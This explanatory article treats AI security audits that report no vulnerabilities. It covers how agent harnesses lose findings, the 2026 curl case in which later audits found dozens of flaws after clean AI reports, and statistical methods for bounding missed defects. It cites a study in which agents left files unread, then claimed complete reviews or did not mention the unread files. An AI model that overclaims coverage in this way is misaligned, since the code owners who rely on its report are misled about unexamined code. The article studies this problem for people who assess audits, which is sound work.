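# Estimating what an AI security auditor missed when it reports finding nothing

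## What a clean report says and what it leaves out

In an AI security audit, a language model searches a program's source code for faults that an attacker could use. The model works as an agent: it opens files, runs commands and chooses each step based on the result of the last one. By late 2026, such audits are ordinary products. Anthropic offers a plugin that scans a whole codebase from inside its coding tool, Claude Code. OpenAI's *Codex Security* connects to and scans a company's repositories, which store its code and the history of every change.

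A *clean report* is one that lists no vulnerabilities. It may mean that the code is sound or that the auditor missed every vulnerability, and the owner of the code can't determine which from the report alone. In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, later audits found vulnerabilities after AI auditors had reported none.

Software engineers had the same problem with human reviewers long before language models could read code, and they adopted several statistical methods for estimating how many faults a search missed. How useful those methods are for an AI audit depends on how the audit runs and what counts as a fault.

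### How an AI audit runs

A *defect* is a fault in the code. A *vulnerability* is a defect that an attacker can use to break a security rule, such as the rule that one customer may not read another's orders. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of what the program is for. Peter Stöckli, a GitHub security researcher interviewed in *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (Zorz, 2026), gives the example of a library method that executes commands because that is the library's job. A method that executes commands is a vulnerability only if doing so is an unintended side effect, and an attacker can exploit it only if untrusted data can reach it.

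For that reason, many audits begin with a threat model, a description of what the program does, where outside input enters and what each user may do. The agent then proposes vulnerabilities, and a later stage tries to disprove them. *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a system of this kind run by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. A *harness* is the ordinary software that picks the files, passes them to the model and sorts its replies. In Cloudflare's system, one group of agents maps the code, and "hunter" agents each take one class of attack and try to break the program, sometimes by compiling pieces of it and making them crash. A separate validator, which cannot file findings of its own, then tries to disprove each claim.

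AI security auditors commonly propose weaknesses in one step and check them in another. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, describes GPTLens, in which one agent suggests weaknesses and another suppresses the doubtful ones. OpenAI's agent tries to reproduce a suspected vulnerability in an isolated environment before anyone sees it, and Anthropic reports a finding only after independent verifier agents have analysed it.

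All this checking is needed because the agents produce many *false reports*, findings that are not real defects of the kind being counted. In GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities*, the model suggested 1,003 possible issues across 40 repositories. A second stage kept 139, and merging duplicates left 91. The researchers checked those by hand and thought 19 worth reporting. They could not reproduce 20 of the others, and they set aside the remaining 52 as having very little impact. Those 52 are false reports only if the count is of serious vulnerabilities rather than all defects.

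The second stage kept none of the model's nine suggested cases of SQL injection (input that inserts commands into a database query) or 16 suggested cases of open redirects (links that send a visitor to an attacker's site). An owner who had asked only about SQL injection would have received a clean report after nine suspicions had been discarded. All nine may well have been unfounded, since the first stage suggests problems that are common in software of that type before anyone has looked for them in the code, but the clean report doesn't establish that they were.

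### How filtering can empty a report

Take an invented case. An agent audits a small photo-sharing service and proposes five vulnerabilities.

- A logged-in user can open a stranger's private album by changing a number in the web address. This is real. The validator tries to reproduce it, but the test copy of the service has only one user account, so the attempt fails and the harness files the candidate as disproved.
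- An attacker can guess the links that reset passwords. This is real too. A second model agrees and replies "Yes, this is TRUE", but the harness accepts a confirmation only if the reply begins with the word TRUE.
- A very large image crashes the upload page, which restarts a second later. This is a defect, though a minor one, and the audit's settings exclude minor ones.
- The search box allows SQL injection. It doesn't, because the database library neutralises the input.
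- A debugging page displays passwords. The page exists only on the developers' own machines.

The final report lists no findings. The harness has removed two vulnerabilities and a minor defect along with two false findings, and the owner sees the same empty report they would have seen if all five had been false.

Both of the bad rejections are plausible. In *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet*, Evron (2026) read the code of 12 open-source harnesses and catalogued 13 kinds of place where they can lose a real vulnerability. The rule about replies that begin with "TRUE" comes from one of these harnesses, the car maker Rivian's ai-sast. Evron also mentions the test environment that cannot exercise an attack, a failure not yet traced to a particular harness. In some set-ups, another harness, raptor, which Evron helps to maintain, marks a finding as clean if the model is confident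 in it but no other tool supports it, even though it would have reported the same finding if the model had only labelled it "suspicious".

### Three reasons for a clean report

An agent may report no defects because there are none, or because it never examined the code that contains them. It may also have examined that code but failed to recognise the defect, or recognised it in a finding that never reached the report.

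Evron classifies misses slightly differently, separating the model's errors from what the harness dropped before or after the model ran. That helps with repairing a harness, but for estimating what an audit missed, it is more useful to ask whether the agent examined the code at all, because that question can largely be answered from a log of its actions.

*Code coverage* is the share of the code that the auditor examined, and it is often incomplete for mundane reasons. Evron found a harness that identifies a file's language by its extension, so it never reads program files without one. Another skips any path containing a word such as "log", so it misses `auth/login.py`, even though login code is especially important to audit. Evron makes no claim about how common such losses are.

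Agents that choose which files to read also leave some unread. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on five review tasks, three of them on code, each small enough for the model to hold all the files in its working memory. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though a file counted as read if the agent saw a single line that appeared nowhere else. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files.

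Smyth and colleagues also planted defects in the files. Agents reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when they had read every line needed to see it, and 1.8% when they had not. The tasks were deliberately demanding, so the 67.9% should not be taken as a rate for audits in general. The gap between 83.2% and 1.8% probably applies more widely, which means that code an agent hasn't read is almost the same as unaudited code.

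Some systems try to catch this. Anthropic's plugin reports what the scan did and did not examine. Cloudflare requeues any hunt that ends with no findings, because a hunt that finishes suspiciously fast usually means something crashed. Its engineers also learned that a model provider's error message can arrive as ordinary text, which the harness then logs as a completed task with no findings.

An agent can also examine a defect and still not report it. *Recall* is the share of the defects present that a reviewer, or a group of reviewers, finds. Measuring it directly requires code whose defects are already known. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, assembled 265 known vulnerabilities from real projects. OpenAI's coding agent Codex found 165 of them (62%) and Claude Code found 192 (72%). Both agents ran on models that their makers have since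 replaced, so these overall rates are out of date. The variation between types of defect is more interesting. Claude Code found 80% of the memory leaks in the C and C++ projects but only 36% of the cases where a program uses memory it has already freed.

In one of the misses that Li and colleagues traced, Claude Code looked at the right function in an image-processing program but failed to recognise the defect. It judged the function safe because of a clean-up step further down, but the program never reaches that step if the function returns early, which is exactly when the fault occurs. In another, both agents opened a file of more than 17,000 lines and searched it for functions that reserve memory. Neither picked out `nlmsg_new`, a function specific to that project, so neither saw the path on which the memory is never released. The defective code would appear as examined in a log of opened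 files, but probably not in a log of the lines the agents reasoned about, if anyone had one. Code coverage measured by the file is therefore an upper limit on how much the agent examined, and often well above the true amount. Smyth and colleagues found that agents missed 32.4% of the planted defects even in runs where they had touched every file.

Agents often miss vulnerabilities even when they are told which files to inspect. *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection* (Xue, Akbarpour and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that were told which Linux kernel files to inspect. Each file contained code that a later security fix had changed. The study tried 37 sets of written instructions with four models on 100 known vulnerabilities, for a total of 14,800 runs. The agent named the correct function, statement and type of vulnerability in 11.1% of runs and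 got none of the three right in 71.2%.

Xue and colleagues then had a model assign a main cause to each failed run. The most common cause, at 29.3%, was that the agent did not meaningfully analyse relevant code that was available to it. Misreading the code accounted for 7.6%, and dropping a candidate before settling the decisive question accounted for 4.2%. Losing or altering a finding between the analysis and the report accounted for only 1.3%. Human checkers agreed with 80.5% of a sample of these labels, so the small percentages are rough. The runs were also single Claude Code sessions, and a long chain of filters has more places to lose a finding.

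### The detection table and its missing row

An owner gets more information from several reviewers than from one. Padberg, in *Empirical Interval Estimates for the Defect Content After an Inspection*, describes the outcome of an inspection as a grid of ones and zeros that records which reviewer found which defect. This grid is the *detection table*. A reviewer can be a person, a model or a single run of a model.

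Suppose that the owner of the photo-sharing service brings in three new reviewers, and that the service really contains five defects.

| Defect | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private albums open to any logged-in user | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Guessable password-reset links | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Large image crashes the upload page | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Download link exposes files on the server | 1 | 1 | 0 |
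| Old sessions stay valid after a password change | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before filling in such a table, someone has to remove the false reports and decide which of the remaining ones describe the same defect. This takes real work. Cloudflare's agents, for example, removed 5,442 of 13,841 findings as duplicates.

Reviewers A and B each found three of the five defects, a recall of 60%, and reviewer C found one, a recall of 20%. Together they found four, so the group's recall is 80%. But the owner can't calculate these figures without knowing about all five defects. The owner's table lists only the four that were reported, so it leaves out the one about old sessions. Based on that table, reviewer A's recall is three out of four, or 75%, and the group's is 100%.

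An owner wants to know how many rows would contain only zeros. These rows represent the *missed defects*, which are present in the code the reviewers audited but which none of them reported. The photo-sharing service has one. When every reviewer reports finding nothing, there are no visible rows, and the number of missed defects could be zero or fifty.

Cloudflare declines to give a recall figure for its own system, saying that nobody has a list of every real bug in a codebase and that any such number is speculative. That seems right for direct measurement, but missed defects can be estimated from four other sources of information. Earlier audits of comparable code can show how many defects such code tends to contain and what share of them this kind of auditor finds. If independent reviewers keep reporting the same defects, fewer are likely to remain than if each reports different ones. When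 the same auditor audits the same code repeatedly, the rate at which it finds new defects gives some idea of how many are left. The owner can also plant known defects in the code before the audit and count how many the auditor reports.

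## What later audits found in curl after AI auditors reported nothing

The best-documented cases of AI auditors reporting nothing are audits of curl. Curl's maintainers publish each confirmed vulnerability as a *CVE*, a numbered record in a public catalogue, and list the first and last releases that contain the flaw. Anyone can therefore check whether a flaw reported in October was already in the code in August.

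curl is also an unusually hard target. It consists of about 176,000 lines of C, and people have been auditing and testing it for years. By the spring of 2026, AI tools from OpenAI and two security firms, AISLE and Zeropath, had prompted between two and three hundred fixes in less than a year.

### The Mythos scan in May

On 6 May 2026, Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, received a report on curl's code generated by Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had limited this model to selected organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws, and someone with access ran the scan for curl.

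The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, curl's security team spent several hours reviewing them and accepted only one, of low severity. Three others were shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes, and the last was an ordinary bug. The report also listed about twenty bugs that it didn't present as vulnerabilities, few of which were false reports.

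Mythos found no memory-safety vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in how a program reserves, uses and releases memory. The list of areas it had examined included all three versions of HTTP in use, the reuse of open connections, and the certificate checks for every encryption library that curl supports.

Stenberg expected people to find more problems, and new reports arrived while he was drafting his post. He saw no sign that Mythos was much better than the earlier tools and thought the excitement about it was mostly marketing. But he wanted more scans, by Mythos and by other models, until they "truly stop finding new problems".

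The next release, version 8.21.0 on 24 June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities, more than any earlier curl release. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* lists four as medium severity and 14 as low. AISLE (2026) had found six of the 18, including a flaw in connection reuse that had been in curl since March 2001. Two others were *use-after-free* flaws, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. According to curl's *CVEs*, the project's table of vulnerabilities, one had been in the code since version 7.88.0 and the other since 8.13.0. Both were therefore present when Mythos reported no memory-safety vulnerabilities, and one was in the HTTP/2 code, which was on Mythos's list of examined areas.

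### The empty lists of 24 August

On 24 August, nine days before the next release, Stenberg wrote on Mastodon that only three CVEs were pending. He added that Mythos "says it can't find any more" and that OpenAI's Codex Security "shows an empty list". Zeropath had found nothing new either.

The post is known mainly through quotations in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026). Stanislav Fort works for AISLE. The clean reports are less well documented than what followed them. The quoted sentences don't give the dates, settings or extent of the scans, and an empty list in Codex Security might only mean that the maintainers had already closed everything it had found.

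AISLE then ran its own system on curl. The next day, Stenberg posted "Mythos: 0 Aisle: 29". AISLE says curl's maintainers dismissed one of the 29 reports as false, assigned CVEs to six and treated the rest as valid but minor bugs. Fort dates three of the six to 26 and 27 August, after Stenberg's post, so some of the six may not be among those 29.

By 28 August the number of pending CVEs had risen from three to ten, and AISLE had reported six of the seven additions. curl published all ten on 2 September with version 8.22.0 and rated AISLE's six as low severity. One of the six bypasses *pinning*, a safeguard that makes a program accept only a server key it already knows, and another involves cookies that should be sent only over encrypted connections.

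### The high-severity flaw

On 15 September, Luna Tong at Anthropic reported a much worse flaw, another use-after-free. Tong found it with OSS Scanner, a new Anthropic service that searches open-source projects for vulnerabilities. *A UAF turned RCE* (Stenberg, 2026) explains how an attacker could use the flaw to run code on someone else's machine.

The attack begins when someone uses curl to upload data over HTTP/2 to a malicious server. The server pauses the upload, sends part of a reply and cancels the transfer, but leaves the connection open. curl cleans up the transfer but leaves behind one pointer to the *handle*, the block of memory where it tracks that transfer. The application then frees the handle. As curl shuts down, it reserves memory for incoming data and, if the sizes are right, gets the block the handle occupied. curl also sends the server a request that leaks internal memory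 addresses, which help the attacker prepare the next step. The server then fills the block with its own data, including the address of a function that curl is about to call.

curl's security team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. They rated it high rather than critical because the attack needs an upload of roughly 135 kilobytes and a sequence of memory allocations that differs from one system to the next. A crash is the likelier result. Even so, curl had published only two other flaws of high severity since 2021, as Stenberg noted in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026).

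Version 8.23.0 came out on 14 October with fixes for 24 CVEs, including this one. AISLE says it found 18 of them in an audit that Stenberg had requested. The French magazine Programmez! reports in *curl 8.23.0* (2026) that the high-severity flaw affects versions 8.12.0 to 8.22.0. The flaw was therefore in the code in May, when Mythos examined HTTP/2 and found no memory-safety vulnerabilities, and it was still there on 24 August. Mythos missed this flaw, which Anthropic's second tool found.

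### The 45 reports of 5 November

That finding persuaded Stenberg to enrol curl in OSS Scanner. On 5 November, Anthropic sent an automated email disclosing 45 vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 rated low.

Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five of the 45 reports (11%), all as low severity, including the one that Anthropic had rated medium. They classed 36 as "just a bug" and three as not bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

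Stenberg thought the reports were high quality but "way too eager" to call their findings vulnerabilities. Most of the problems were theoretical, and no user had run into them. He called the severity of the findings "trivial" and wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if this continued.

His reading is fair as an assessment of how much danger curl's users were in. The reports seem more useful for estimating how many defects earlier audits had missed, because 41 of the 45 described real defects in the code. A count of all defects would be about eight times as large as a count of vulnerabilities alone.

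The count of five also depends on curl's decision to raise its requirements for a low-severity vulnerability, so that more far-fetched cases would count as ordinary bugs. About 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in 2026 turned out to be "just a bug", compared with 80% of this batch, and the new standard probably explains some of the difference. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted six confirmed vulnerabilities on 9 November, when only 34 of the reports were public, so the maintainers seem to have downgraded at least one later. Disputes over what counts as a vulnerability affect every method of estimating missed defects.

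### How many flaws were already there on 24 August

Flaws published after 24 August count against the clean reports only if they were in the code that day. curl's table lists nine flaws in curl and its library that the project published on 2 September. All nine affected version 8.21.0, the current release on 24 August, and all had entered the code by version 8.14.0.

Three of the nine were probably the CVEs already pending when Stenberg wrote his post. The other six are those AISLE reported from 24 August onwards.

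Two of the October flaws can be added based on the versions they affect. One is the high-severity flaw, which dates from 8.12.0. The other is a stack overflow, a crash caused here by a function that calls itself too many times. Curl's *vuln 8.8.0* lists it among the flaws in that older version, and it was still present in 8.22.0.

| Flaw | In the code since | Severity | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
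| OpenSSL pinning bypass | 7.45.0 | Low | 2 September |
| Domain-scoped public-suffix cookie | 7.46.0 | Low | 2 September |
| Connection reuse with the system's certificate store | 7.71.0 | Low | 2 September |
| wolfSSL certificate cache overrides a callback | 8.9.1 | Low | 2 September |
| Secure cookie attribute bypass with a tab | 8.13.0 | Low | 2 September |
| OpenSSL provider use-after-free | 8.14.0 | Low | 2 September |
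| Stack overflow in `curl_mime_free` | 8.8.0 or earlier | Low | 14 October |
| HTTP/2 upload use-after-free | 8.12.0 | High | 14 October |

On the day of the clean reports, the code therefore contained at least eight vulnerabilities besides the three CVEs then pending. This count is low because it includes only two of the 24 flaws that curl published in October.

The other 22 were probably in the code on 24 August too. CERT-FR's *Multiples vulnérabilités dans Curl* (2026), an advisory from the French government's computer emergency team, lists all 24 and gives the affected versions as those before 8.23.0. The last of those, 8.22.0, came out on 2 September, so a flaw in it was absent on 24 August only if a programmer added it in the nine days between. If no flaws were added in those days, the clean reports missed 30 vulnerabilities (six from September and 24 from October).

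The number may still grow. In his *Daniel's week* email of 14 November 2026, Stenberg counted 18 more CVEs pending for the next release, planned for 9 December. Some of these flaws may be newer than the clean reports, so each would need the same check.

### What the case leaves open

These results are a poor basis for ranking the tools. AISLE sells a product that competes with OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Fort's article sums up the result as "six to zero" and ends with an offer to audit the reader's code. Curl's maintainers decided which reports were valid, so the facts don't rest on AISLE's word alone. But AISLE's own earlier scans had missed the same six flaws. It had reported six others in time for the June release, when all of the September ones were already in the code.

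The tools also changed between scans. AISLE says it made important improvements to its product in late summer. Stenberg doesn't know which model OSS Scanner uses or how often it rescans a project. The later audits may have found more because the tools had improved, or because the code was scanned again, since the same tool can miss a flaw on one run and find it on the next.

The dates on which curl published the flaws are a poor guide to how quickly people were finding them. The maintainers had refused all vulnerability reports in July to get some rest, and Stenberg warned in a post in his blog's *Tag Archives* that a queue might have built up. AISLE then did an audit at his request. The pause and the audit would both have increased the number of flaws published in September and October, even if curl had been no worse than before.

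Seven of the eight flaws in the table are low severity, so an owner who cared only about serious vulnerabilities would count one miss. That miss alone would have made the clean reports misleading, though an attacker would have had great difficulty exploiting it.

The main limitation of this evidence is that it comes from curl alone, which isn't a typical project. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) describes AISLE's audit as curl's fifth official external one. Each round of fixes removes the flaws that auditors find easily, so the remaining flaws tend to be ones they miss. An AI auditor might find a larger share of the defects in ordinary code, which probably has more of them. The case is also well known because the clean reports turned out to be wrong. Clean reports that prove correct don't attract such attention, so an owner can't use curl's experience to estimate how often a clean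 report is wrong.

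## From zero findings to a probability that defects remain

Other people kept looking for defects in curl after the August audits, which showed its maintainers how much the audits had missed. An owner who has only a clean report must estimate what was missed from the auditor's recall, the share of existing defects it finds. If an auditor has a 50% chance of finding each defect in code of this kind, independently of the others, it would miss a single defect half the time but would miss all of ten defects in only about one audit in a thousand. Its clean report is therefore much stronger evidence against ten defects than against one.

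### The largest number that could plausibly have escaped

If recall is $r$, each defect escapes with probability $1-r$, and $N$ defects all escape with probability $(1-r)^N$. By convention, statisticians rule out a value that would have produced the observed result less than 5% of the time. Setting $(1-r)^N$ equal to 0.05 and solving for $N$ gives the zero-findings limit:

$$N = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-r)}$$

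| Recall | Limit | Smallest number of defects ruled out | Chance that this many would all escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 2 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 5 | 3.1% |
| 0.1 | 28.4 | 29 | 4.7% |

Even if an auditor's recall is 90%, a clean report can't rule out a single defect with 95% confidence, because the auditor would miss that defect 10% of the time. Ruling it out takes a recall above 95%. Claude Code's recall was 72% in tests by Li and colleagues, and at that rate a clean report would not rule out one or two defects.

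Doctors use the same calculation for side effects that no patient has yet had. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) explains it with an example that *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) reuses. A dye used in X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new dye has caused none in its first 167 patients. The highest risk compatible with that record at the 5% level is about 3/167, or 1.8%, twelve times the risk of the old dye.

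This shortcut, the *rule of three*, puts the upper limit on an event's probability at about $3/n$ after $n$ trials without the event. The three comes from $\ln(0.05)$, which is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients without an adverse event.

In the medical case, the number of trials is known and the probability is unknown. In an audit, the recall $r$ is the known probability and the number of defects is unknown, so the equivalent shortcut is $3/r$. It is close to the exact bound when recall is low, giving 30 instead of 28.4 at a recall of 0.1, but at 0.9 it is too high, giving 3.3 instead of 1.3.

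The limit applies to all of the audited code, so adding up separate limits for its parts would overstate it. If an auditor with a recall of 0.5 finds nothing in any of ten components, the limit is 4.3 defects for each component and also 4.3 for the whole program, while adding the ten limits would give 43. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes a similar criticism of the rule of three, that combining several of its limits gives a result more pessimistic than the intended 5%.

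### Adding what is known about similar code

A limit of 4.3 doesn't mean the owner can be 95% sure that at most four defects remain. The formula gives the same limit for a ten-line script as for a new web browser, even though the browser almost certainly contains more defects. To get a probability, the owner needs a *prior*, a statement of how likely each number of defects was before the audit.

Suppose earlier audits of comparable code suggest an average of $m$ defects. A simple prior is the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of events that occur independently at a steady average rate. It gives $N$ defects a probability of $e^{-m}m^N/N!$.

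For the auditor to find $k$ defects and miss $j$, the code must contain $k+j$ defects and the auditor must find exactly $k$ of them. The product of those two probabilities can be rearranged:

$$\frac{e^{-m}m^{k+j}}{(k+j)!}\cdot\frac{(k+j)!}{k!\,j!}\,r^k(1-r)^j=\frac{e^{-mr}(mr)^k}{k!}\cdot\frac{e^{-m(1-r)}\,(m(1-r))^j}{j!}$$

The right-hand side is the product of two Poisson probabilities, one for the findings, with mean $mr$, and one for the missed defects, with mean $m(1-r)$. The second doesn't contain $k$, so the number of missed defects has the same distribution however many defects the auditor found.

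If the owner expected $m = 5$ defects before the audit and recall is 0.8, they should expect one missed defect whether the report lists no defects or ten. A clean report lowers the estimate of how many defects the code contained from five to one, but only by removing the four that the auditor was expected to find. The probability that at least one defect remains is $1-e^{-1}$, or 63%.

The result depends on treating $m$ as known. An owner who is certain that such code averages five defects can't conclude from a clean report that this code is better than average. Most owners are less certain, and a *gamma distribution* with shape $a$ and rate $b$ is a convenient way to express their doubt about $m$. Its mean is $a/b$, and for a given mean, a larger $a$ means more certainty.

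For any given $m$, the auditor finds nothing with probability $e^{-mr}$. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density, which is proportional to $m^{a-1}e^{-bm}$, by that probability. The product is proportional to $m^{a-1}e^{-(b+r)m}$, another gamma distribution with the same shape and a rate of $b+r$. Its mean is $a/(b+r)$, and since a share $1-r$ of the defects escapes, the expected number missed is

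$$\frac{(1-r)\,a}{b+r}$$

Before the report, the expected number of missed defects was $(1-r)a/b$, so a clean report now lowers the estimate. Take $a=1$ and $b=0.2$, which gives an exponential distribution with mean 5. At a recall of $r=0.8$, a clean report lowers the expected number missed from 1 to 0.2, and the probability that at least one defect remains is 17%. Each finding would have added 0.2, so a report of ten defects would leave an expected 2.2 missed.

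These figures depend heavily on the prior. For the new dye, Winkler and colleagues put the 95% upper limit on the risk at 0.11% using a prior based on the old dye's record, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three. Under a family of priors meant to express ignorance, the limit ranged from almost zero to 1.8%. Observing no events in 167 patients provides too little data to override the prior, and a single clean report usually provides even less.

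### When recall is uncertain

So far we have assumed that the owner knows the auditor's recall, which is rarely realistic. Smyth and colleagues found that an agent's recall is high for code it has read and close to zero for code it hasn't, and the owner may not know which lines it read.

Suppose $m$ is 5 and the auditor is equally likely to have a recall of 0.8 or 0.05 on this code. With a recall of 0.8 it would miss 1 defect on average, and with a recall of 0.05 it would miss 4.75, so before seeing the report the owner expects 2.88 missed defects.

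The report is then clean. An auditor with a recall of 0.8 returns a clean report with probability $e^{-4}$, or 1.8%. For an auditor with a recall of 0.05, the probability is $e^{-0.25}$, or 77.9%. Since the two were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the auditor is the weak one is now

$$\frac{0.779}{0.779+0.018}=97.7\%$$

The expected number of missed defects is 0.977 × 4.75 + 0.023 × 1 = 4.66. The owner expected five defects before the audit, and nearly all of them are probably still there. The owner has learned from the audit that the auditor is weak, but has learned almost nothing about the code.

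A report of three defects would have been far more reassuring than a report of none. A weak auditor would almost never find three, so the owner could be 99% sure that the auditor was the strong one and would expect it to have missed only 1.04 defects.

A clean report always has two possible explanations, good code and a poor auditor, and it mainly changes the owner's estimate of whichever they were less sure of beforehand. In this example the owner was sure that such code averages five defects, so the report lowered their estimate of the auditor's recall. If $m$ instead has the exponential prior with mean 5, the code might well be nearly free of defects. A clean report then raises the probability that the auditor is weak to only 80%, and the expected number of missed defects is 3.08. This is slightly more than the 2.88 expected before the report, and about 15 times the 0.2 that remained when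 the owner knew that recall was 0.8.

Other gamma priors with the same mean give very different answers.

| Prior for $m$, all with mean 5 | Expected number missed if recall is 0.8 | Expected number missed if recall is 0.8 or 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 5 | 1.00 | 4.66 |
| Shape 20, rate 4 | 0.83 | 4.57 |
| Shape 1, rate 0.2 (exponential) | 0.20 | 3.08 |
| Shape 0.1, rate 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.77 |

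In the last row, the owner believes that most programs of this kind contain almost no defects and a few contain a great many. A clean report is then strong evidence that the audited program is one of those with almost none. Some software may fit this pattern, but an owner would need records from many comparable programs to know.

Small doubts about the auditor's recall matter too. With $m$ fixed at 5, consider an owner who starts out 99% sure that recall is 0.8 and gives a 1% chance that the auditor is the weak one. After a clean report, the owner should raise that 1% to 30% and expect 2.1 missed defects, compared with 1 if recall were certain to be 0.8.

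Using the average recall, which is 0.425 in the example, underestimates the number of missed defects. With the exponential prior, it gives 0.92, less than a third of the correct figure. The error in the zero-findings limit is even larger. The limit is 5.4 at a recall of 0.425, but 44.9 if the auditor is equally likely to have either recall. Large numbers of defects are missed together only when the auditor is weak, and averaging the two recalls hides that possibility.

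Uncertain recall also undermines the assumption that an auditor misses each defect independently. If an agent skips a folder, it misses every defect there. In the worst case, a single failure leaves the whole report empty, such as when a harness logs a provider's error message as a completed task. If that happened in 6% of audits, a program with a thousand defects would still get a clean report at least 6% of the time. No number of defects could then be ruled out at the 5% level, however good the model was.

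Software testers faced the same difficulty in the 1990s. Some had proposed judging programs by *testability*, the probability that a program fails a test if it contains a fault, which corresponds to recall in an audit. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *Acceptance Criteria for Critical Software Based on Testability Estimates and Test Results*, point out that a single value for testability is unrealistic because it assumes that any faulty program would fail at one known rate. They instead used a range of failure rates to calculate the probability that a program is correct after a run of tests without failures.

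The lower end of that range matters a great deal. In their calculations, one assessor gives the program a 10% chance of being correct and assumes that a faulty program fails at least once in a million runs. Another gives it a 50% chance but allows for failure rates as low as one in a hundred trillion. After a million successful tests, the first assessor is more confident that the program is correct, because the assumed minimum failure rate outweighs the lower initial trust. Test results can't correct that assumption, since under Bayes' rule a possibility given zero prior probability stays at zero. An owner who assumes that an auditor's recall is at least 0.5 takes the same risk.

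### Reasoning from the worst prior

An owner may be unable to defend any complete prior for the code or the auditor. *Conservative Bayesian inference* is a set of methods for this situation, developed largely at City, University of London for software in nuclear plants and other safety-critical systems. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds, among all the priors that fit those beliefs, the one that leads to the worst conclusion.

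*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) considers an expert who is 99% sure that a system's probability of failing when called on is at most 0.0005, and who states no other belief about it. Before any testing, the most pessimistic prior consistent with this belief puts 99% of the probability on a failure rate of exactly 0.0005 and the remaining 1% on a system that always fails. Under that prior, the overall probability of failure is about 0.0105.

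A system that always fails would not pass even one test, so after successful tests the 1% in the worst prior moves to a failure rate low enough for the system to have passed those tests but high enough to do harm. After 50 tests without failure, the worst-case probability is 0.00057, and after 1,000 it is 0.000504. It never falls below 0.0005, because the expert said nothing about smaller values.

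With good prior evidence, the method can also require less testing than the classical one. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculate how far a driverless car must travel without a fatal accident to show, with 95% confidence, that it is as safe as a human driver. The classical method, which applies the rule of three to the human fatality rate, gives 275 million miles. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human needs only 69 million miles, while one who is only 10% confident of that needs 476 million.

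These calculations concern how often software fails in use, not how many defects it contains. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, note that ten defects behind an obscure menu threaten fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. Failure rates in ordinary use can understate security risk, however, because attackers deliberately look for defects in features that most users never open.

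A version of the method based on the probability that software has no faults at all avoids this problem. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, argue that this is what the checking of aircraft software really supports. The checkers expect to find nothing, and a fault at that stage would cast serious doubt on how the software was developed. If $p$ is the probability that the software is free of faults, and faulty software fails with probability $q$ each time it is used, then it survives $n$ uses with probability

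$$p+(1-p)(1-q)^n$$

The first term doesn't shrink as $n$ grows. It also holds for any pattern of use, including an attacker's, as long as "fault" covers everything an attacker could exploit.

*Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) considers an assessor who can justify a value for $p$, the probability that the software has no faults, but not for $q$, the probability that it fails on a given use if it does have faults. The paper derives the value of $q$ that gives the lowest predicted reliability. This value is intermediate, because faults that cause constant failures would already have shown up and faults that almost never cause failures do little harm. If $p$ is 0.5 and the software has run for a year without failing, the worst-case probability that it survives another year of equal use is still above 80%.

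### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic

The usual objection to these bounds is that they are too loose to use. Bishop and colleagues, who developed the method, concede that a bound based on prior belief alone is too conservative for practical use. Under such a bound, to claim a failure probability of one in a thousand, an expert would need to be 99.91% sure that the true value was below one in ten thousand.

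*Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) applies the approach to a company's record of building fault-free software. In the simplest model, the expert states one belief about how often the company succeeds, and the worst-case estimate does not improve after any number of trouble-free products. If the expert states a second belief, the estimate improves slightly. After ten products had each passed 10,000 tests, the expert's doubt that the company's success rate was at least 99% fell from 10% to 7.1%.

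Worst-case assumptions can also require many more tests. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) compares the worst case with a uniform prior, which treats all failure probabilities as equally likely. To reach a 99% chance of no failure in the next 46 uses, an assessor with the uniform prior needs 4,602 tests without failure. An assessor who accepts only a few facts about that prior, and assumes the worst about the rest, needs between about 39,000 and 47,000.

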